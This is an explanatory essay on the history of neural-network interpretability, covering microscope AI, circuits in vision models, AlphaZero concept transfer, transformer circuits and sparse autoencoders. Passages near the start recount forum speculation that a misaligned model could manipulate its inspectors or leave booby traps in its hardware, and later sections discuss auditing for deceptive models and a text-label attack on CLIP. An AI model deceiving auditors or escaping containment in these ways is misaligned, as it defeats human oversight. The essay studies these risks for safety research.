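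People value oracles and tools for their outputs, whereas users of a microscope would study the network's features and weights. Gwern imagines a model trained on a large collection of chemical structures to recognize which ones make useful drugs. As a tool, it would pick out promising new structures for doctors to test. As a microscope, it might help chemists discover which molecular properties it had learned to detect, and they could then design drugs with those properties.

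Microscope AI, as Cammarata named it, owed much to Carter and Nielsen, who had written in *Distill* about using AI to augment human intelligence. Olah had also written something similar in an earlier essay, quoted in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, where he compared a neural network to a telescope. Someone who looks through a telescope learns a little about the telescope but much more about the stars. Similarly, he argued, pictures of a network's internal representations teach people at least as much about the data as about the network.

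### Why a microscope might be safer

In the comments on the 2019 post, Steven Byrnes wrote that the important safety feature is that the system doesn't model the consequences of its outputs. If it never models how people will react to an output, it can't choose outputs that will manipulate or deceive them. No agent can have this feature, since even a robot vacuum has to predict what its motors will do. An oracle may or may not have it. One that picks whichever answer will leave the user with the most accurate beliefs is modelling the user's reaction, even though its purpose is harmless.

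Hubinger replied that he wanted exactly this from myopia, the property he hoped overseers could check for instead of looking for deception directly.

Keeping a model away from the world does not guarantee that it has this feature. Ofer, another commenter, pointed out that developers have to train a microscope too. Training a model to predict the next word of a text rewards it for good answers, much as training an oracle would. He thought the only real difference was what people did with the model afterwards, so the training itself had to be safe. Another commenter asked why people couldn't then train an agent by trial and error, disconnect it and study what it had learned. Olah thought such agents raise a much wider range of accident concerns than models trained on fixed data.

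Another objection was that a large enough training process might be dangerous even on a computer connected to nothing. Researchers who looked at the learned parameters might be manipulated by them, or the system might find a way to affect the world through its own hardware. The commenter added that an isolated computer could even be more dangerous than an agent with controls, because the agent's faults might show while it was still fairly weak.

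Byrnes half-jokingly suggested burying the computer in an underground bunker, training the model there in encrypted form, cutting the power and digging it up to inspect it. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could leave booby traps on the hard drive. Someone else suggested giving the model almost no information about the universe, perhaps by training it only on an abstract game such as Nomic, in which players change the rules as they go, so that it could not tailor an attack to human beings. Byrnes thought this might be safer but would make the model far less useful, since it would contain no information about, for example, the causes of Alzheimer's disease.

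Nobody in this exchange had evidence about real systems, but the danger from training seems more basic than the danger from reading. Training on a fixed dataset scores a model on its predictions, and how people later interpret its weights doesn't affect that score. A model would have a reason to plant something in its weights only if it already had an aim beyond prediction and expected people to look. It would then be the kind of deceptive model that worried auditors, and microscope developers would need much the same tools to detect it.

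### Hubinger's assessment

Hubinger judged each proposal in his overview on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is "training competitive" if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry it out without losing that lead. It is "performance competitive" if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

Hubinger thought that microscope AI probably fails on outer alignment if the test is how a perfect predictor would behave. He relied on Paul Christiano's argument about Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which favours short programs. Some of these programs might contain reasoning agents that predict accurately until they have a chance to influence an important decision. But no computer can run the ideal method, and Hubinger wrote that practical approximations could be completely fine. The check for optimisation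 might also remove the problem.

The plan's approach to inner alignment is unusual because it tries to avoid optimisers altogether instead of giving them the right objective. Developers would stop if their tools detected any optimisation. This avoids some of the worst problems, but it requires a distinction between predicting and optimising that may not exist. Suppose a model learns to predict a strong chess player's next move. To predict well, it may have to search for the best move itself. Hubinger thought that any model that can work out the best action for an agent in a given situation is probably running some kind of optimisation. Developers would have to rule out questions about the best action, answer them without optimisation, or find another way to make them safe.

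Even if the distinction is sound, researchers need tools good enough to apply it in time. A model might begin to optimise, and perhaps to deceive, before anyone could detect the change. The vision studies offered little help with this problem, because the team had no optimiser to study.

Training competitiveness also has two parts. Hubinger expected that developers could train powerful predictors competitively, given the success of models such as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He left open how expensive it would be to extract what the predictors had learned. The team's work on curve detectors was not encouraging on that point, since studying one family of ten neurons took months.

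He called performance competitiveness perhaps the biggest question mark. A microscope would be no use for tasks that need fine motor control, or for large numbers of small decisions that would be too expensive to give to people. It might do well where a few important decisions matter most, as in running a company or doing AI research, because the cost of involving a person would be small compared with the value of a better decision. Customers might also pay extra for a human decision-maker, who may find it easier to negotiate with other people. People could also use what they learned to safely build other systems for the tasks a microscope can't do.

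### The competition from agents

Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to win. The economic reason is that people slow things down. If human review takes up a fraction h of the time a process needs, then making everything else instantaneous can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

1/h.

In his example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so improving the program can at most double the speed of the process. A competitor who removed the person would not have this limit.

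People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", humans play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

His other reason, which he considers more important, is that the ability to act makes a system better at learning. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each one and what experiment to try next should learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives data. An agent can also always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument is about capability, not safety, and its strength depends on how much a system gains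 from choosing its own data.

A microscope has a partial advantage over the tools Gwern had in mind, which need a person to approve every suggestion. Learning a principle from a microscope takes a lot of work, but only once, and people can then apply the principle for years without the model. This would be an advantage in drug design or economics, where a single discovery may be worth a great deal, but not in high-speed trading.

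Olah mostly agreed with Gwern. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and was mostly betting on the other uses of interpretability. But he disliked how readily the AI safety community had accepted that somebody must build agents, given how much it talked about avoiding a race to the bottom. He had some hope that machine-learning researchers might come to value understanding over benchmark scores, which would make microscopes more natural to build. Even without that change, according to the post, if the leading group of developers had very good interpretability tools and a large lead, it might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to align agents.

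The industry has since moved towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this shift to business sense and user demand, roughly the pressures Gwern described.

### What the vision studies added

InceptionV1 was a reasonable first test of microscope AI because it predicts labels for photographs and takes no actions. Olah's team showed that they could read some of its features and circuits, which made the third step of the proposal more believable. But to be useful, microscope AI also has to reveal something people did not already know, and most of what the team found was familiar, such as the fact that cars have windows above their wheels.

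The high-low frequency detectors were the best candidate for new knowledge. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen of them in one early layer. Olah and colleagues wrote that the neurons had confused them at first but seemed simple and elegant in retrospect. In an aside, they mentioned the hope that interpretability will teach people better abstractions for thinking about the world, and suggested that the detectors were perhaps "a small success" of this kind.

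"Small" is accurate. Photographers already know that a sharp subject stands out against a blurred background. The team learned that a vision system can use this contrast as a general cue for where objects end. That is interesting, but it is far from knowledge that could guide an important decision.

The methods are also better at finding familiar concepts. A researcher has to recognise the concept in a feature visualisation or a set of photographs, which is easiest when the concept already has a name. An unfamiliar concept may look like noise, or like several unrelated things. The high-low frequency detectors were an exception, but they were simple and near the input. The vision results therefore made it credible that people could read parts of a predictive model, but gave very little reason to think that what people learned would be valuable enough to replace an agent.

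### A similar pattern in the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues also described a more ambitious way to learn from a network. Researchers might find an unknown feature in an artificial network, predict that it exists in animals, and then discover it there. Some neuroscientists had told Olah's team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate for such a discovery.

Ding, Tran and colleagues did something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, which appeared in February 2026. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording thousands of neurons in the first area of the cortex that processes vision. They then trained neural networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. On new photographs, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice,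 after an adjustment for noise in the recordings.

The trained model let the researchers run experiments that would have taken too long with a live mouse. For each neuron, they first searched for the image that excited it most. They then generated 20 images that were as different from one another as possible but still produced at least 85 per cent of that maximum response in the model. Features that stayed the same across all 20 were presumably necessary for a strong response, while those that varied were not. Of more than 41 million patches of natural photographs tested on the model, only 0.006 per cent excited a neuron as strongly as the generated images did, so recording responses to ordinary photographs would have been a very slow way to find the pattern.

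Many neurons divide the area they respond to into two parts. In one part, the neuron responds to different pieces of a preferred texture, while in the other it responds to a particular fixed pattern. The texture part tends to prefer finer detail. Ding and colleagues showed the generated images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to each neuron's best image, not far below the 85 per cent the model had predicted. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in a University of Göttingen press release that these are the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background.

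This resembles what the high-low frequency detectors seem to do in InceptionV1. The match is not exact, because the mouse neurons tolerate shifts in the texture on only one side. The study also did not set out to test a prediction from InceptionV1, and the two lines of research were not entirely separate. Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the study, was among the people Olah and colleagues thanked in 2020 for discussing links between their work and neuroscience.

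The mouse study has most of the elements of microscope AI. The researchers trained a model to predict, used it to form a hypothesis about the world, and checked the hypothesis in living animals. The check matters because a network can learn things that are false or true only of its data. But the researchers learned mainly from the model's predictions of how each neuron would respond, and did not have to read the algorithm inside it. By Olah's distinction, they used the model partly as a tool.

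### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

The clearest case of people learning from a model's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, nevertheless found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its internal activity. This is good evidence that a network can learn human concepts without human examples, but the study didn't teach chess players anything new.

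Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the program had and people lacked. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game and settles on the best. The researchers compared its activity along the chosen continuation with its activity along worse ones. If z⁺_t and z⁻_t are lists of neuron outputs at step t of the better and worse lines, they searched for a direction v, in the same sense as in *Zoom In*, that satisfies

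v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t,

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's coefficients as small as possible, so that most are zero. A direction that passes is a candidate for whatever idea made the better line attractive.

Most candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they looked for a student that did not yet know it. The student was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Requiring a student that did not yet know the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's own games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Fewer than two in a hundred candidates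 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A correct answer was the move that AlphaZero would play.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
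|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so several moves later White could give up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth about six, and still have the better position. Without that weakness, White would be lost. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but one called a plan from another puzzle on the same concept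 "not natural".

Schut and colleagues rightly call the study a proof of concept. The sample was small, with four players and about a hundred attempts, and some of the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general instead of the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers did make that comparison with the artificial students, which learned much more from positions chosen to illustrate a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This suggests that looking inside the program helped the researchers select better lessons.

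However, the grandmasters never saw the directions inside AlphaZero, and no one could say in words exactly what the concepts were. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, as chess players have done for years, and the internals were used to choose which moves to show them. This falls short of the readable account of a model's knowledge that Olah imagined, but it may be a more practical way to teach ideas that are hard to name.

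AlphaZero is also an agent, trained to choose moves for their consequences, so the study does not test whether a microscope would be safer. It supports the commenter who asked why people couldn't study an agent after training. Chess illustrates Gwern's point about competition, because someone who only wants to win would still do better to let the program play than to learn from it.

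## Would the method carry over to larger models and to language?

A researcher could accept the circuits team's findings about curves and dog heads and still doubt that the method would work on a language model. Olah shared some of these doubts. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an interview released in August 2021, he said the objection that scared him most was probably the one about size. He called himself relatively optimistic, by which he meant perhaps more than 50 per cent, and said he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic" because the work was his own.

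### The arithmetic of size

Olah thought the curve circuit was probably the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is several million times larger.

| | Parameters | Size in curve circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Curve circuit | 50,000 | 1 |
| InceptionV1 | 6.8 million | 136 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.5 million |

If a circuit of this size takes one person three months, which is probably optimistic given how long the curve family took, GPT-3 would need 875,000 person-years of work. Olah said that having 1,000 people audit networks systematically didn't seem entirely crazy if the stakes were high, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested 100,000. At that rate, 1,000 people would take 875 years and 100,000 would take about nine.

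This calculation assumes that every part of the network is new, but Olah pointed out that networks contain recurring patterns. Rotational symmetry had made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler, and he found it encouraging that a single pattern could simplify a circuit so much. But the same reduction would only bring GPT-3 down to the equivalent of 3.5 billion parameters. Shrinking it to the curve circuit's original size would take nearly four such reductions multiplied together, since four would shrink it by a factor of 6.25 million.

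He also expected features to become clearer as models improved, in line with his curve of interpretability against model strength. The later comparison of nine vision models found no sign of this.

Another possibility was to study larger structures first. Olah had noticed clusters of neurons that do similar things, and regions where all the weights follow one pattern, like tissues in a body. Just as a doctor treating a heart problem doesn't have to examine the foot, researchers worried about manipulation might find the part of a language model that handles social reasoning and study only that part closely. This could greatly reduce the work, though a thousandth of GPT-3 would still be as large as 3,500 curve circuits. The approach would depend on a reliable map of the model. If the map assigned a harmless function to a region that contained some of the machinery for manipulation, researchers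 would miss that machinery.

Wiblin asked about having AI systems do the analysis. Olah called this a good fallback but not his favourite option. He admitted that his reluctance was partly aesthetic, because he liked the idea of people understanding things. He also worried that many proposals combined immature ideas from alignment research with immature ideas about circuits, which would give them more ways to fail.

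Wiblin also pointed out that neuroscience has a far larger research community and has not come close to explaining the brain. Olah agreed this was a real concern, but thought people studying artificial networks had large advantages. They can record every neuron on any input and they know every weight, while neuroscientists usually record a few neurons at a time and are still mapping the connections. A vision network also applies the same neuron at every position in an image, so it might have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological network.

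These are good reasons to expect faster progress than in neuroscience, and most of them apply to language models too. But access to the data doesn't by itself explain how a network works. The circuits team had complete access to InceptionV1 and still didn't understand most of its neurons well.

### Why polysemantic neurons multiply the work

Counting parameters also understates the problem, because a weight is easy to read only if the neurons at both ends have one meaning each. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, a major challenge for their whole programme. They reasoned that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 pairings of meanings.

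To see why, suppose that the earlier neuron responds to wheels, cat legs and three other things, while the later one responds to cars, cat faces and three others. The network has a single weight w between them. If the earlier neuron's output is a, the later neuron's sum changes by

w · a,

whatever in the image produced a. Each of the five earlier meanings therefore affects each of the five later ones, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 relationships. A positive w might be there because wheels are evidence of a car. The same w makes wheels count as evidence of a cat's face, which is presumably a side effect that other weights have to cancel. A researcher can't tell from w alone which of the 25 relationships help the network and which it has to correct for.

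The problem gets worse with longer chains. Adding a third neuron that also has five meanings gives 125 possible routes from an early meaning to a late one. Researchers can rule some out by checking which inputs occur together and what the neighbouring neurons do. But small circuits were appealing because people could understand them without first understanding everything around them.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that researchers didn't know why these neurons form, though one theory was a shortage of space. If that theory is right, a larger model won't necessarily have fewer of them, because it has more neurons but would also benefit from representing more things. He didn't know which effect would be stronger as models became very large.

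He was also concerned about features hidden between the neurons. Suppose a network spreads one feature evenly over 10,000 neurons. If the feature has strength 1, it could add just 0.01 to each neuron, which a researcher looking at one neuron would probably dismiss as noise. A later neuron that gives each of them a weight of 0.01 would receive

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1,

so it would read the feature at full strength. This is a serious difficulty for auditing, because someone could inspect every neuron separately and miss a feature that the network uses constantly.

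Olah suggested that researchers might "unfold" a network into a larger one whose neurons each have one meaning, or learn to reason carefully about circuits even though their neurons mix several meanings. In 2021 nobody had shown that either approach would work on a large model.

### The problem with residual networks

The forum commenter who described very deep residual networks as "massaging" their data had noticed a real difference in how they compute. In InceptionV1, each layer builds its features from the outputs of the layer before. In a residual network, layer l adds a correction f_l to a running result x_l:

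x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l).

After L layers, the result is the original input plus all the corrections:

x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_(L−1)(x_(L−1)).

A feature might therefore develop through dozens of small changes, and no single layer would contain a neuron that computes it. Looking only at the weights between neighbouring layers would also miss some connections, since any layer can use what a much earlier one added.

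The team had found curve detectors in a residual network. But when some of the same researchers designed a network to be easy to interpret, they removed the residual connections so that information would have to pass through every layer. They could do this because they were building a small model for study, but people who wanted to audit GPT-3 had to deal with residual connections, which transformers like GPT-3 use throughout.

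### A test on a game-playing agent

Researchers tested the method on two other kinds of vision system, and that small network was the first. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The agent saw one image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and produced probabilities for its next move and an estimate of its chance of finishing the level.

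Feature visualisation, one of the circuits team's main tools, failed almost completely. Beyond the first layer, it produced only "featureless clouds of color", and none of the researchers' adjustments made a noticeable difference. The researchers thought the agent probably recognised objects from small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts work in the game but give unpredictable results on the unnatural images that feature visualisation searches through.

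They had more success with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a layer contributes to an output. Let a be the activity of a hidden layer and F(a) the agent's estimate of success. The researchers in effect raised the activity from zero to its actual level and added up the changes in F due to each neuron:

attribution_i = a_i · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a_i)(αa) dα.

The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they divide the whole change in the estimate among the neurons. The researchers then grouped the results into a few directions, some of which clearly corresponded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies.

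This let them explain specific mistakes. In one frame, the agent's estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

They also tested their interpretation by editing the network. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, multiplying the layer's activity by

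P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes whatever lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The original agent hit a buzzsaw and failed in 0.37 per cent of levels. After the edit, this rose to 12.76 per cent, while its failures for other reasons barely changed. That is good evidence that v really did help the agent to see buzzsaws, and it is the kind of test the team had promised for the dog-head circuit.

The edit also showed that the explanation was incomplete, because the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20 per cent of levels. By that measure, removing v made the agent only about 39 per cent blind to them. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 per cent before the agent's other abilities suffered. An auditor who found and removed a dangerous mechanism could face much the same problem.

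### Does diverse training make features readable?

Hilton and colleagues could find readable features only in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which locates objects. The game also varies at the level of objects, since it shuffles their layout but uses the same few pictures and rules every time. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that a network usually forms readable features at a given level, such as that of whole objects, if its training data varies enough at that level, and otherwise does not. A network trained on data with little variety can succeed by memorising it, without features that work more generally.

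To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows averages of the published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
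| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The overall trend is strong, but the ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The raters could sometimes guess which agents had seen few levels, because those agents' estimates of success rose more smoothly. They also stopped rating when they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues described the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

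If the finding holds more widely, it is encouraging for language models, which learn from extremely varied text. Olah cited the study in his interview as perhaps the most rigorous evidence that better models are easier to interpret. But the experiment changed the variety of the training data, not the size of the network. It supports the idea that a model which generalises well has clearer features, but provides little evidence about whether a model with a thousand times more parameters would have them.

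CoinRun also shows why readable features aren't enough to establish what an agent wants. In the original game the coin is always at the far end, so an agent that aims for the coin and one that aims for the end behave identically. Other researchers later trained agents in this way and then moved the coin. The agents ran competently to the end of the level and often missed it. Hilton's team had found a feature for coins that raised the agent's estimate of success. That would make sense in either kind of agent, because seeing the coin means that the end is near. (The team had itself noticed that coins and the long walls at the end of a level appear together, which makes their contributions hard to separate.)

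### Neurons that can read

The second test involved CLIP, a much more capable system that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions instead of sorting them into a fixed list of categories. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study led by Gabriel Goh and published in *Distill* in March 2021, examined the half of CLIP that processes images.

The early layers contained many of the features the team knew from other vision models, which is further evidence for universality at that level. The last layers contained features unlike any the team had seen. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Neuroscientists had found similar neurons in people, including one that responded to pictures of the actor Halle Berry and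 to her name.

A larger model with a different task also had recognisable features, and many were more abstract than InceptionV1's dog heads. Researchers would often not have thought to look for them. Olah told 80,000 Hours that about 5 per cent of the last layer concerned geography, which he would not have guessed "in a hundred years". The team also found neurons for almost every characteristic that American discrimination law protects, including pregnancy and disability. Olah thought this was a reason to watch for biases that nobody had been testing for, such as discrimination against parents. It is also a good reason to start with what the neurons do instead of searching for a list of expected concepts.

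Because some of CLIP's neurons respond to text, the researchers suspected that text could fool the model. When they stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. Olah thought people had exaggerated the danger of such attacks, but he valued the result because it turned a claim about neurons into a prediction about behaviour that anyone could check.

Rohin Shah warned against concluding that CLIP mistook the apple for an iPod. The picture contained both an apple and the word "iPod", and CLIP might well have represented both even though it had to choose one label. Other researchers then found that wording the options more carefully made the trick much less effective.

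In another experiment, Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the correct answer to each picture in a standard test set, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 per cent. But tiny changes to the pixels could still make CLIP misclassify a picture with the correct label in view. Adding another label restored the right answer, and further pixel changes made CLIP wrong again. Fort ran several experiments to find out why but found no clear explanation. The reading neurons therefore accounted for the effect of the labels but not for the effect of the pixel changes.

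The researchers also noticed that CLIP could often recognise San Francisco in their own photographs, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. According to OpenAI, they could not find a San Francisco neuron despite their best efforts, and the ability didn't seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They believed the information was somewhere in the network's activity, either as a direction or in a more complicated shape.

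This is only an anecdote, but it points to a problem for auditing. The researchers knew that the ability existed and had complete access to the network, yet they still could not find out how it worked. Someone auditing a model for deception would not know in advance whether there was anything to find.

### What would be different about language?

Shah's main question about language was about equivariance, the symmetry that had made the curve circuit manageable. He wondered what equivariance would look like in a language model, and whether it is common in networks trained on any realistic task or specific to vision.

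The method may not carry over as well to language, because text has no transformation as simple as rotation. A photograph of a curve is still plausible when someone rotates it, so a vision network needs detectors for every angle. Reversing a sentence usually produces nonsense, and swapping two nouns can change who did what to whom. Language does have regularities that might help in a similar way, since most sentences still make sense when one month or first name replaces another. But nobody in 2021 had shown that these would cut the work by anything like a factor of 50.

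Feature visualisation doesn't transfer easily to language either, because it depends on making many small adjustments to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. A word like "cat" can't be adjusted slightly, only replaced with a different word.

When several listeners of 80,000 Hours asked whether the method would extend to language, Olah said it was hard to know before trying. He saw no fundamental reason why it shouldn't work, though he thought people could reasonably be sceptical until somebody demonstrated it. He had only recently switched to language models and called himself an amateur in the area, but his group had already reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits, which had seemed "quite easy".

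There was already a lot of research on language models, much of it about a model called BERT. Olah described most of this work as top-down. Researchers would choose a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun, and test whether they could predict it from the network's activity. He wanted to work upwards from the parts, as he had with vision models. To do that, he would have to extend the idea of a circuit to cover attention heads, a component that InceptionV1 doesn't have.

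### Why study the largest models?

Starting with small models and working up can be a sensible way to address worries about scale, and Olah thought that safety researchers also needed access to the largest models, because some problems don't exist in smaller ones. His example was that large language models sometimes gave false answers to questions that they answered correctly in another context. A small model struggles to say anything coherent, so researchers can't study comparable behaviour in it.

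He also noted that as models grow, their average error falls smoothly and predictably, but particular skills such as arithmetic can emerge suddenly. He suspected that a change in the underlying circuits caused these jumps. If so, a larger model could still surprise a researcher who had fully explained a smaller one.

Olah estimated that safety researchers who depended on models built by others worked one to three years behind. They needed special software to run the models and help from engineers who knew how to use it. He gave the CLIP study as an example of work that would have been impossible without access to a state-of-the-art model.

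An obvious objection is that a safety group that trains very large models may speed up the development it worries about. Olah said he had a lot of sympathy for this objection, but he replied that larger models were basically inevitable, so the acceleration would be small compared with what safety researchers would gain. He added that if large models turned out to be inherently dangerous, only research on them was likely to produce evidence convincing enough to bring about a slowdown. His argument depends on how much one company speeds up development, which he did not estimate.

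### Language models without neurons

The first detailed results came in December 2021, when Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Olah and other researchers at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The paper studied models with at most two layers, far smaller than GPT-3.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of ordinary neurons then process each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list, which makes the transformer a residual network. The Anthropic researchers studied models without the ordinary neurons, leaving only attention heads.

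Residual connections turned out to help here. Because every head adds to the same running list, the researchers could multiply out the weights and write the final prediction as a sum of separate routes from input to output. In a model with one layer of attention, the score for a possible next token c is roughly

score(c) = B(t_n, c) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(j) · M_h(t_j, c).

Here t_n is the current token, and B records which tokens tend to follow it directly. A_h(j) is the share of attention that head h gives to the token at position j, and M_h records how much attending to that token raises the score of c. The researchers could read B and M_h as tables that link one token to another. They didn't need feature visualisation to name anything in between, because the rows and columns of each table were already words. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table had about 2.5 billion entries,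 so the researchers relied on summaries and on the largest values.

This account predicted a peculiar kind of mistake. Suppose a head attends from "in" to an earlier "keep" and raises the score of "mind", as in "keep it in mind". The same head attends from "at" to "keep" and raises the score of "bay", as in "keep it at bay". Because M_h depends on the earlier token and not the current one, the head also raises "bay" after "keep it in" and "mind" after "keep it at". An explanation is much more convincing if it accounts for a model's errors as well as its successes.

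In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The researchers found that some pairs of heads had learned to continue repeated text. For example, a story might mention a Captain Ferreira and use the word "Captain" again a page later. At every position, a head in the first layer records which token came just before. When the model reaches the second "Captain", a head in the second layer finds the earlier token recorded as following "Captain", which is "Ferreira", and raises that token's score. This works even for names the model never saw in training, because it depends only on the repetition. The researchers called the second head an induction head.

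The researchers clearly drew on the vision work. They again treated the weights as a program to be read, multiplied weights together across several steps, and looked for recurring patterns. They also answered part of the doubt about language by finding algorithms in models trained on real text. Their account was more complete than those in the vision studies because it ran all the way from the input to the output.

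The researchers developed the framework on models without ordinary neurons, which hold roughly two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and they reported much less success in understanding those neurons. Leaving them out avoided the problem of polysemantic neurons, which had been a major obstacle in vision. The framework was therefore good evidence that circuits exist in language models, but it left open whether anyone could understand the circuits of a standard one.

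### How the doubts have fared

Researchers have since made real progress on polysemantic neurons, mainly through sparse autoencoders, which come close to the "unfolding" that Olah and his colleagues hoped for in 2020. If x is a layer's activity, the autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i,

where each d_i is a direction, f_i is its strength and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|.

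The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps most of the strengths at or near zero. There can be far more directions than neurons, so each direction is more likely to have a single meaning.

In 2023 Anthropic researchers used the method to separate 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into thousands of features, most of them much easier to understand than the neurons. In 2024 they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, much as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron had responded to both words and pictures. The method also found the curve detectors in InceptionV1 that the original studies had missed.

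This is fairly strong support for the claim that features are directions. Scale is still a difficulty, because nobody can read 34 million features by hand. Researchers now routinely have language models write the labels, so the fallback that Olah liked least in 2021 has become normal practice. Autoencoders also reproduce a model's activity imperfectly, and whatever they miss goes unexplained. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that simple detectors trained directly on a model's activity recognised harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority.

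Finding circuits among the features has proved harder. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a particular prompt. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is the same sort of evidence as the buzzsaw edit, but it comes from a full-sized language model.

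But Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured a small part of what the model did. Each graph also covers one prompt, whereas the curve circuit described how some neurons behave on any image. The 2025 method took attention patterns as given, so it could partly explain what the neurons do but not why a head attends where it does. In 2021 researchers had been able to explain attention in models without ordinary neurons.

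The people closest to the work disagree about what to do next. By December 2025, Nanda's team had adopted a pragmatic approach in which researchers start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and use more elaborate tools only if that fails.

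## How did interpretability become a funded safety priority by the end of 2021?

At the start of 2021, most published work on circuits came from one team at OpenAI and its collaborators. Outsiders could read the articles in *Distill* and find project ideas on its chat server. By the end of the year, a new company had made interpretability central to its plans, and a large grant-maker had invited researchers elsewhere to propose projects.

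### An essay for longtermists

*Transparency and AGI safety*, posted on 11 January 2021, makes the case for interpretability to longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. Its author thought AGI was fairly likely to go well without any special effort, but still saw several reasons to work on interpretability.

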